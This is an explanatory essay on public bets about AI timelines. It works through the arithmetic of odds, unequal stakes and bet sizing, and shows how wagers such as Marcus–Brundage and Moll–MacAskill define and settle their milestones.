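# Betting on AI timelines: bet size, unequal stakes and changing one's mind

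## What a bet on an AI date is and why people make one

A bet on an AI date is an agreement between two people in which who pays whom depends on whether AI reaches a stated milestone by a stated day. The parties usually publish the terms under their own names. The milestone is often some form of transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did. The person who wins if the milestone arrives in time is the short-timeline bettor, and the opponent is the long-timeline bettor. In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the arrival date, meaning how likely they think each year is. People usually quote the median, or midpoint, of that distribution.

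### A dispute that argument has not settled

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That estimate was the biggest reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

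Others interpret the same year differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania grants that AI has improved as fast as the industry predicted, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Even among people who fear an AI catastrophe, most expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

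In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together two people who disagree about AI timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI research done by AI would become self-reinforcing and produce systems more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

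Forecasts differ partly because of wording. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about timelines may be dating a capability, an effect on the physical world or the moment when human decisions stop mattering. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the even-chance date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the survey's designers could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

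More discussion does not reliably bring the sides together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%. The two groups then read each other's arguments, with rewards for predicting what the other side would say. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had dropped to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction, and their forecasts did not converge either. The article's explanation is that people's existing beliefs influence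 them much more than the arguments do.

A bet requires two people who still disagree after discussing a question but agree on a test to settle it.

### Credence, stakes and odds

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that some event will happen by a certain date, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. These probabilities are their credences, and A is the short-timeline bettor. Each puts up a stake, which is the amount they pay if they lose, and the ratio between the stakes gives the odds. If both stake $100, the odds are 1:1. If B stakes $200 against A's $100, the odds are 2:1 and the stakes are unequal.

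A and B would both accept either bet, though A prefers 2:1 and B prefers 1:1. A's expected gain is the chance of winning times B's stake, minus the chance of losing times A's own stake. At 1:1 that is 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20. B expects to win four times in five, so B's expected gain is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60. At 2:1 A's expected gain rises to 0.6 × $200 − 0.4 × $100 = $80, and B's falls to 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40. Both expect to gain because each thinks the other is mistaken, but they can't both be right, since whatever A wins B loses.

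Let *p* be A's credence, *a* A's stake and *b* B's stake. A's expected gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which equals *p*(*a* + *b*) − *a*, and this is positive whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). That fraction, the short-timeline bettor's share of the total stakes, is called the implied probability. It is the credence at which the bet breaks even for someone who values money equally in all outcomes. Bets on AI may not fully meet that condition, because the event itself may change what money is worth. B expects to gain whenever B's credence is below the implied probability. So both expect to gain at any implied probability between B's credence of 20% and A's of 60%.

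| A stakes | B stakes | Implied probability | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | 67% | −$20 | $140 |
| $150 | $100 | 60% | $0 | $100 |
| $100 | $100 | 50% | $20 | $60 |
| $100 | $150 | 40% | $50 | $50 |
| $100 | $200 | 33% | $80 | $40 |
| $100 | $400 | 20% | $200 | $0 |

A would refuse the terms in the top row, and B would have no reason to go beyond 4:1. Between those limits, the two are dividing a surplus created by their disagreement. Their expected gains always add up to 40 cents for every dollar the two stake in total, because their credences are 40 percentage points apart. An implied probability of 40% splits the surplus evenly, but they don't have to settle there. If B finds out that A would go as high as 60%, B can hold out for something close to A's $150 against $100, so bettors who want good terms have a reason not to reveal what they really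 believe.

An onlooker therefore learns little from the agreed odds. Someone who knows only that A and B bet at 2:1 can infer that A's credence is above 33% and B's is below it, but A's could be 35% or 95%.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that a panel of judges would decide whether AI could perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus put up $2,000 and Brundage put up $20,000, which implies a probability of 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Taken at face value, the terms mean that Brundage thought the probability was higher than 91%, which is a strong claim. They mean only that Marcus thought it was lower, and a person could take his side while still believing that AI would more likely than not succeed. The two men therefore warned readers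 not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The parties can fix this by publishing their credences alongside the terms. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* includes both credences. Remmelt, who collects $25,000 if there is a crash, puts his chance of winning at roughly 25%, and his opponent puts it at about 4%. A reader can use these numbers to calculate the full range of odds both could accept, from 3:1 to 24:1.

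### Four reasons to bet

Some people bet for profit. On B's beliefs, an even bet of $100 is worth $60 and one of $10,000 is worth $6,000, so a bettor with this motive wants the largest stake they can afford to lose, at the best odds the other side will accept. The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed people with confident economic views to back them in the stock market instead. In Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, the economist Bryan Caplan replies with the example of someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% by January 2022. Share prices may already reflect that fall, in which case the forecaster can be right and still have no reason to buy. A bet against someone who denies the forecast avoids this problem. Caplan's point supports betting as a way to test a belief, but it does not show that a private bet pays better, and a bettor who cares only about returns might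 reasonably prefer the market.

The second purpose is to show that one means what one says. Alex Tabarrok, also an economist, argued in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest person. He was writing after the election forecaster Nate Silver had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's work, had objected. An even bet of $100 that is worth $20 to A is worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $100 = −$80 to someone who announces A's 60% but privately believes 10%. At a stake of one dollar, though, the bluff costs only 80 cents, which the bluffer may think is a fair price for the attention, so a bet of this kind has to be large enough that losing the money would matter to the bettor. Caplan goes further in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) and treats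 an intellectual's refusal to bet as a mark of fraud.

Tabarrok added that, since Silver's model put the odds on Barack Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, and could have tossed a coin to decide which. A coin toss removes any suspicion that the forecaster is backing a favourite, but it is less good at catching a false probability. Someone who says 60% but believes 20% expects to lose 40 cents per dollar of the combined stakes on one side of the bet and to gain 40 cents on the other, so the expected result of a coin toss is zero. Letting the critic pick the side would be a harsher test.

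Bets can also locate the real disagreement, or "crux". The EA Forum's *Betting* page mentions this use, along with signalling the strength of one's views and challenging a critic who seems insincere. In February 2026, for example, Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks the talk about AI has lost touch with reality, offered Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, a $5,000 bet that the US economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. The conditions for "normal" included unemployment no higher than 18% and a fall of no more than 35% in professional and business services employment. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander replied that his median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or broadly human-level AI) was the early 2030s and that effects so deep might take a few years more, but that he would take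 the same bet for 2036.

The offer was useful before any money moved, because it clarified where the two disagreed. They had looked like opposites, yet Alexander was not prepared to back an upheaval by 2029 on those terms. Their disagreement was about the seven years after that. Alexander's answer also separated the arrival of the technology from its effect on jobs, much as Hanania does. The size of the stake hardly matters for clarifying a disagreement. Negotiating the dates and thresholds is how the two sides find out where they differ, and it goes better if both state their credences instead of hiding them for advantage.

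Finally, a bet leaves a record. Marcus and Brundage said they meant theirs to add concrete predictions to the public discussion. Unusually, neither can profit from it. Each pledged to give his full stake to charity whoever won, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Caplan's Bettor's Oath, which he quotes in Econlib (2013), also covers conduct after the result, with a promise not to shame a losing opponent. A bet made for the record can be small, but it needs wording that a stranger could apply years later.

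Such records matter because they bear on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose A makes fifty forecasts on unrelated subjects, each at 60%. If about thirty come true, A is well calibrated. If forty-five do, A was too cautious, and if only ten do, A was much too confident. One bet cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. In the invented example, A gives the event a 60% chance and B gives it 20%. If it happens, B's forecast was not necessarily unreasonable, because B gave the event one chance in five. The event is three times as probable on A's credence as on B's, while a miss is twice as probable on B's (80%) as on A's (40%). Either result is therefore weak evidence, and only a reader who knows the credences as well as the odds can use it.

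Public bets on AI range from $100 to $200,000. In June 2022, Alexander staked $100 that AI would learn within three years to draw several objects in the arrangement a user describes (Astral Codex Ten, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). In August 2026, Andrew Ho put up $200,000 against explosive US growth, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

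## Choosing the event and the odds

People who disagree about AI often use the same word for different things, so a bet needs an event that both sides would recognise. The written rule that decides who has won is called the resolution criterion. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year later. Lee contrasts it with a forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's definition of AGI is AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. Using that definition, the panel gave a median date of 2050.

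If a bet on AGI doesn't define the term, the two sides can look at the same AI systems and end up arguing about whether AGI already exists. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who puts himself "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks AGI has arrived, but he means an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Gary Marcus thinks the belief that AGI is close rests on a confusion.

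A precise definition can also be awkward to apply. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) as competently as he could. Taelin called this definition objective, but someone would still have had to measure how well he proves theorems.

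### Benchmark scores

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a given date. Some of the milestones were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a score above 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A third party can check such scores in a published document without having to trust either bettor.

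Even for a test like MATH, the two men had to write many detailed conditions. They barred calculators, because a program that can run code may reach the answer without much reasoning. They also excluded any result from a model whose training data contained the test questions. Milestones that weren't tests needed more conditions. For a robot that unloads a dishwasher, they set an error rate below 1% and a speed limit based on a time study of dishes, and they promised to settle disputes by emailing the relevant paper's first author.

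The weakness of benchmarks is that someone betting on long timelines can lose the bet and still be right about the economy. Barnett saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of tests and AI reshaping the economy, and he noted that researchers usually replace a beaten benchmark with a harder one. He later pointed out that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so even 80% would not show much competence in a subject.

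### Tasks that a panel judges

Tests that come closer to what people mean by general intelligence usually need a human judge. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They took the tasks from lists Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had followed robotics less closely and neither wanted the result to depend on hardware.

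| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
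| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Both men must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at a modest cost, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule prevents Marcus from winning merely because no company thought it profitable to build AI that writes obituaries. Another rule prevents Brundage from winning with ten separate systems each built for one task, although some tailoring is allowed.

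All this gives the judges a lot of discretion, and the bettors can't know in advance how the judges will use it. Judges may disagree, for example, about whether a piece of writing is Pulitzer-calibre. The maths task looked more objective, but it covered "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how anyone would test that. Litt and Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, worked out a narrower version. The AI has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers rely on results already in computer-checked libraries or close to them. The amount of extra reading that "close" permits was still to be announced when the bet began.

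Bettors can reduce this discretion by giving the judges a narrower task. In a $1,000 bet described in Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges whom both sides accepted in advance will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. They will decide whether the researchers behind each paper gave an AI agent a single high-level goal and left it to do the rest, from the literature review onwards. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put the chance of a "yes" at 11%.

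Brundage accepted 10:1 odds against himself because he wanted to test views he had already stated in public. According to a note on the terms, the odds reflect his strong confidence. He needs a credence of about 91% to break even, which is demanding given the list of tasks. Even if AI is certain to manage the six ordinary and expert tasks and the proofs, that makes only seven, and Brundage still needs a prizeworthy book, a prizeworthy screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. If these three were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 55% to give a 91% chance of at least one. If they tend to succeed or fail together, each would need a higher chance.

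Other forecasters were far less confident. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. On the same assumptions, 17% corresponds to a chance of only about 6% for each of the three hardest tasks. If the winner were to keep the money, Brundage's expected loss at those odds would be 0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000 = $16,260. But each man gives away his stake whatever happens, so Brundage gives up less by offering generous odds. He risks the choice of charity for $20,000 and some of his reputation.

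The deadline is a year away, and AI has progressed faster on some tasks than on others. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. The reading task looks like the safest bet to be solved, as Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. They gave 90% for the proofs task, even though Marcus and Brundage had placed it among the hardest.

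Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large software jobs when the result is easy to check. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at jobs of this kind that would take a person years. So the 10,000 lines in the criterion are no longer a remarkable length. The "reliably" and "bug-free" requirements are harder to meet, because the code has to come from a plain-language request, and a non-expert making one may have no automatic test to run.

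Video games are less certain. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI will play Pokémon, or something equally difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. The bet requires more, since AI must pick up almost *any* new game within hours.

The bet probably depends on the remaining tasks. Brockman told an interviewer in 2026 that a physicist had given OpenAI's model a problem he had worked on for some time, and that it had produced a solution 12 hours later. The panel would have to decide whether any such result shifts a paradigm. Readers of the original announcement disagreed about the writing tasks. One thought that prizeworthy books and screenplays went well beyond AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal, while another thought both could be feasible. On this evidence, Brundage could plausibly reach seven tasks, and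 the others would depend on the judges' literary and scientific standards.

### An official growth figure

Economic statistics can show whether AI has changed how much people produce, which many of the arguments are about. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a wide range of views. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others find it plausible that the world economy could grow by more than 30% in a single year.

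On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on this subject on X, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied the same day with terms. They settled the wording in public over the next day. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 between them on fast growth. Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against it, so the odds are 4:1 and the implied probability of fast growth is 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the clauses, most of which are meant to prevent a win on a technicality.

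The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head (output per person after inflation) is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. That is far outside normal experience. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project total GDP to grow by less than 2% a year for the next decade. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports a pace similar to the threshold, 15% a year, in the most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic's economists, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself. Anthropic does not present that scenario as a prediction.

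The bet is on output per head, whereas Anthropic's figure is for the whole economy. If the economy grew by 15% and the population by 0.5% in the same year, output per head would rise by only 1.15/1.005 − 1, or 14.4%. MacAskill's side could therefore lose even if the extreme scenario came true almost exactly.

Both sides use one named data series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that publishes the national accounts, so neither can switch to a more favorable measure of growth afterward.

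The "previous peak" is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year before the quarter in question. Moll posted this clause, which protects his side from losing because of a rebound after a recession. Suppose output per head falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and is back at 99 a year later. It has grown by more than 16% in a year but is still below its level before the slump. Under the clause, it would have to reach 115. The clause makes no difference in an economy that grows steadily, because the previous peak is then the figure from a year earlier.

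Only human beings count when output per head is calculated. If official statistics ever included AI systems in the population, output and population could both double, leaving output per head unchanged. The fast-growth side would then lose even though output had grown as it predicted. MacAskill posted this clause, so each side wrote the terms that protected it.

**Close calls.** BEA publishes a first estimate for each quarter and then revises it. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third estimate for that quarter. Outside that band, they act on the release as it stands, and later revisions do not reopen a settled bet. Without this clause, $240,000 could depend on an early figure of 15.1% that was revised to 14.8% a few weeks later.

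The fast-growth side can win as soon as a qualifying quarter appears. The other side has to wait until BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034. If the result is ambiguous, for example because BEA has dropped the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. The parties have not yet chosen an arbiter, so they may have to agree on one during a dispute.

**Payment.** The $300,000 covers three separate bets. MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Nobody is liable for a partner's losses. The parties will adjust the amounts for consumer price inflation since August 2026. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. No third party holds the money, and the parties rely on one another's reputations.

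Alex Tabarrok commented in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he did not think either side was bluffing and that he would side with Moll.

Careful drafting can't change what GDP measures. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that economists have good reason to associate GDP with prosperity when they compare countries, or one country over time, but that if two possible futures have different technologies, the one with faster growth isn't necessarily more prosperous. He thinks we should often hope for the slower one. If he is right, AI could transform life by 2033 without producing the 15%, and Moll would win fairly under the terms of the bet while being wrong about the question most people thought they were discussing.

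Earlier bettors hedged against this by adding a second measure. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins his bet with Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. AI-run factories would presumably use a lot of energy even if statisticians struggled to value their products. But a second way to win also makes winning more likely, so the odds have to account for it.

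### Seventeen conditions at once

Freddie deBoer's February 2026 offer to Scott Alexander also used economic statistics, but it depended on many of them holding at once. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complained that a bet was now the only way to get scepticism taken seriously. He preferred economic indicators to "AGI" or "the Singularity" because undefined terms let people keep moving the goalposts, as he put it in a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*.

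Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions that must be true on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. Besides the limits on unemployment and on professional and business jobs, they require US GDP, adjusted for inflation, to be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The S&P 500 share index must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%. DeBoer would therefore lose his $5,000 if the economy either collapsed or boomed. Other conditions cover inflation, profits, wages, inequality and the earnings advantage of graduates.

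He wins only if he is right about all 17 conditions, though each limit seems generous and some readers thought he could hardly lose. If the conditions were independent, his chance of winning would be the product of their separate chances.

| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that all 17 hold, if independent |
|---|---|
| 99% | 84% |
| 97% | 60% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 90% | 17% |

At even stakes, deBoer needs a better than 50% chance of winning overall, so on this assumption each condition needs about a 96% chance of going his way. Brundage, by comparison, can lose on two of his ten tasks and still win the bet.

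The conditions are not really independent. An upheaval that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also damage household incomes and share prices, so several conditions would fail together, and without one all 17 would hold. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, traders priced each condition separately, from 92% for the two safest to 71% for the riskiest. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be the product of those prices, about 8%. Yet traders gave deBoer about 60% in the market on the whole list. The chance that all 17 hold can't exceed the chance that the riskiest one does, 71%, so a price of 60% suggests that traders expected the other 16 to add little risk. These are play-money prices, perhaps taken at different moments, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 60%. If Alexander had staked the same amount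 as deBoer, deBoer would have an expected loss of $4,200 at 8% and an expected gain of $1,000 at 60%.

The riskiest condition was that no occupational category used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for employment data, would lose half its jobs. Kling thought this rash, because a small category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 with little effect on the economy. Traders disagreed about whether "category" meant the broad groups or the detailed occupations, and one said interpreters and translators were already vulnerable. Because the term was undefined, the bet could be decided by something neither writer cared about. Apart from this condition, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, although he expected many or all of the limits to be exceeded within six or eight.

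The next riskiest, at 78%, was that labour productivity (output per hour of work) would not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. This makes the GDP limit less generous than critics assumed. To grow by 35% in three years, an economy would have to grow by about 10.5% a year. Unless people worked many more hours, productivity would pass its limit long before the economy had grown that much.

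Some critics still thought the list self-defeating. One trader objected that deBoer could win even during growth faster than any rich country had seen for decades, or lose because of layoffs in one occupation. DeBoer replied to Kling that the thresholds had been hard to set. Unemployment had reached about 15% a few years earlier, in the pandemic, and he did not want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. He set wide limits because his criterion does not specify a cause. He could have required that AI be responsible, but then somebody would have had to judge whether it was, and the bet would have lost the advantage of being settled by public statistics.

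### Reading unequal stakes

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, handled measurement by trusting a person. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by an average of about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years.

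Caplan and Karnofsky agreed to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan decides the result, which he admits makes him the judge in his own case. He has promised to include "weird" production that official figures might miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds either of the two outcomes *plausible*, a lower standard of proof than in the Moll bet. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, no money changes hands and a backup judge names a winner for the record.

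The stakes imply a probability of 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. A reader of the announcement asked Caplan whether Karnofsky thought his chance of winning was above one in six but below one half, or whether something other than odds had determined the sizes of the stakes.

Like any agreed odds, these imply only a minimum for Karnofsky's credence that he would win, and only if he wanted to profit in expectation. He may have thought he would probably win, since a credence of 70% would have given him even more reason to accept than one of 20%. He did say that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period and that he was expecting something unprecedented. These remarks reveal more about his reasoning than the odds do, but they don't give a probability.

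The terms may well have depended on more than the odds. Caplan might have been offering a bargain to attract an opponent, or Karnofsky might have held out for better terms than he needed. Either of them could have picked round numbers. Also, $5,000 is unlikely to be worth the same after a fourfold boom as after the loss of half the world's output. The announcement does not indicate which of these played a part.

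Moll risks four times as much as MacAskill in the growth bet, but that doesn't mean Moll is four times as confident. A sceptic has to offer odds of this kind to attract anyone who thinks the event is unlikely but possible. Suppose Moll's credence is 5% and MacAskill's is 30%. Moll expects to gain 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $7,500, and MacAskill expects to gain 0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000 = $5,000. With these invented credences, MacAskill is less certain than Moll and still thinks he will probably lose.

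Odds also describe beliefs only at the time of the agreement. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stands to win $25,000 or lose $5,000. He later lowered his estimate of his chance of winning from a quarter to about one in eight. At one in eight, the bet has an expected value of 0.125 × $25,000 − 0.875 × $5,000 = −$1,250 for him, but he is keeping to the original terms.

### Even odds against a 30% claim

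A challenger can choose odds that don't test the claim under dispute, as Barnett and Besiroglu did in 2022. They were answering a post whose author thought there was a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, which they considered strongly overstated. They offered to bet at 1:1 that AI would reach no more than one of the seven milestones by January 2026, or at 3:1 in their own favour that it would reach no more than one by January 2030.

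Someone who gives an event a 30% chance thinks it probably won't happen. If they bet $1,000 at even odds that it will, their expected return is 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = −$400. In the 3:1 version, Barnett and Besiroglu's opponent would stake $3,000 to win $1,000, which requires a credence above 75%. At 30%, the expected loss is $1,800. Someone who meant the original claim should refuse both bets, so a refusal is no evidence that the claim was exaggerated.

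Several readers made this objection. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their two milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance ought to give the milestones much more than that. One critic agreed to give them somewhat more than 30%, but saw no reason to go as high as 70%.

A little arithmetic shows what they were disagreeing about. Let *D* be dangerous AI on the post's schedule, with a probability of 30%, and let *M* be two or more milestones by the date of the bet. Then

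P(*M*) = 0.3 × P(*M* given *D*) + 0.7 × P(*M* without *D*).

If we assume, generously to Barnett and Besiroglu, that dangerous AI would certainly bring two milestones with it in time, the right-hand side exceeds 50% only if P(*M* without *D*) is above about 29%. For the 3:1 offer, it has to be above about 64%. Someone who believed the 30% claim could therefore accept or refuse, depending on how likely they thought AI was to pass these tests without becoming dangerous, a probability the post had not given.

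The generous assumption is also doubtful. Readers pointed out that an AI might be dangerous through software alone, even if robots still broke dishes. The dates don't match either, because three to seven years from April 2022 runs to 2029, while the even-odds bet ended at the start of 2026. The post's author took the 2026 version at 1:1, which showed confidence in the milestones, particularly the MMLU exam and a coding benchmark, but his credence in dangerous AI could still have been 30%.

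To challenge the 30% figure, a sceptic has to offer odds with an implied probability below 30%. For example, the sceptic could stake $3,000 against the believer's $1,000 that the dangerous event, or something very close to it, won't happen. The break-even credence is then 25%. The believer would expect to gain 0.3 × $3,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = $200, ignoring the complaint that money might be worth little to the winner in such a world. A sceptic at 5% would expect to gain $800. Both should accept, and the believer would at least need to explain a refusal. This is also "3:1", but with the larger stake on the other side. One reader of the 2022 offer seems to have taken it this way round and described it as a bet against a chance of more than 25% by 2030. Stating who pays how much in each case prevents that mistake.

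Some platforms don't allow unequal stakes. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's charitable betting site, requires both sides to put up the same amount. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by some date can therefore make a favourable bet there only by betting against it, even if many people in the field say 5%.

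## Deciding how much to stake

Odds fix the ratio between two stakes but not their size. All three pairs in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* bet on the same event at the same 4:1 odds, but Andrew Ho staked $200,000 and Benjamin Moll staked $40,000.

Someone who cared only about expected profit would stake everything they own on any favourable bet, but almost nobody does that. Some people in the AI debate say money matters little to them and then ask for a small stake. This is puzzling, because someone who doesn't care about money shouldn't mind losing a lot of it.

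The economist Scott Sumner described his own version of this attitude on Econlib in December 2024. He wrote that even a million-dollar lottery win would no longer change his life, and that he cares far more about his remaining time and avoiding aggravation. But a loss could still hurt. He thinks of his savings as "our money", would want to consult his wife before a large bet, and expects she would not enjoy watching him lose thousands of dollars on politics.

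Before the 2024 US election, Sumner gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, while he recalls the betting markets giving 60–65%. At a price of 62.5 cents for a contract that pays $1, a $100 stake would buy 160 contracts, with an expected value of $120 by his estimate. He bet nothing, because an expected gain of $20 did not seem worth the trouble of opening an account. A $10,000 stake would have raised the expected gain to $2,000, but it was enough money that he would have needed to discuss it with his wife, and a loss would have mattered to them both.

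### Too small for one, too large for the other

Two people can also fail to agree on a bet size. In 2025 Vasco Grilo, who writes about effective altruism and doubts short AI timelines, said he was open to bets of up to $10,000. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that $10,000 was "maybe too small" to be worth it.

Greenblatt suggested that Grilo send him $50,000 immediately. If AI could not automate the job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would send back $75,000. Otherwise he would keep the money. The bet defined the job as it was in 2025, so Grilo could not win just because engineers had moved to tasks that AI still did badly. Payment at the start lets the bettor with short timelines use the money before the predicted event, which might make money worthless.

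To reach $75,000, Greenblatt added a fifth to the $50,000 and then added interest at 4.5% a year for five and a half years:

$50,000 × 1.2 × 1.045^5.5 ≈ $76,000,

which he gave as $75,000. The added fifth sets the odds. Leaving interest aside, Grilo would risk $50,000 to gain $10,000, so the implied probability of automation is 10,000/60,000, or about 17%.

Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large fraction of his savings. He also thought the interest rate was too low, since he expected shares to return perhaps 10% a year. At that rate, $75,000 paid in five and a half years is worth only about $44,000 today, so he would have done better to buy shares even if he had been certain to win the bet. Greenblatt would have had to promise about $101,000 to leave him a gain of one fifth in present value.

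A smaller version of the same bet would probably have failed too, because Grilo agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. He doubted that explosive economic growth would follow, and that disagreement needed a different bet.

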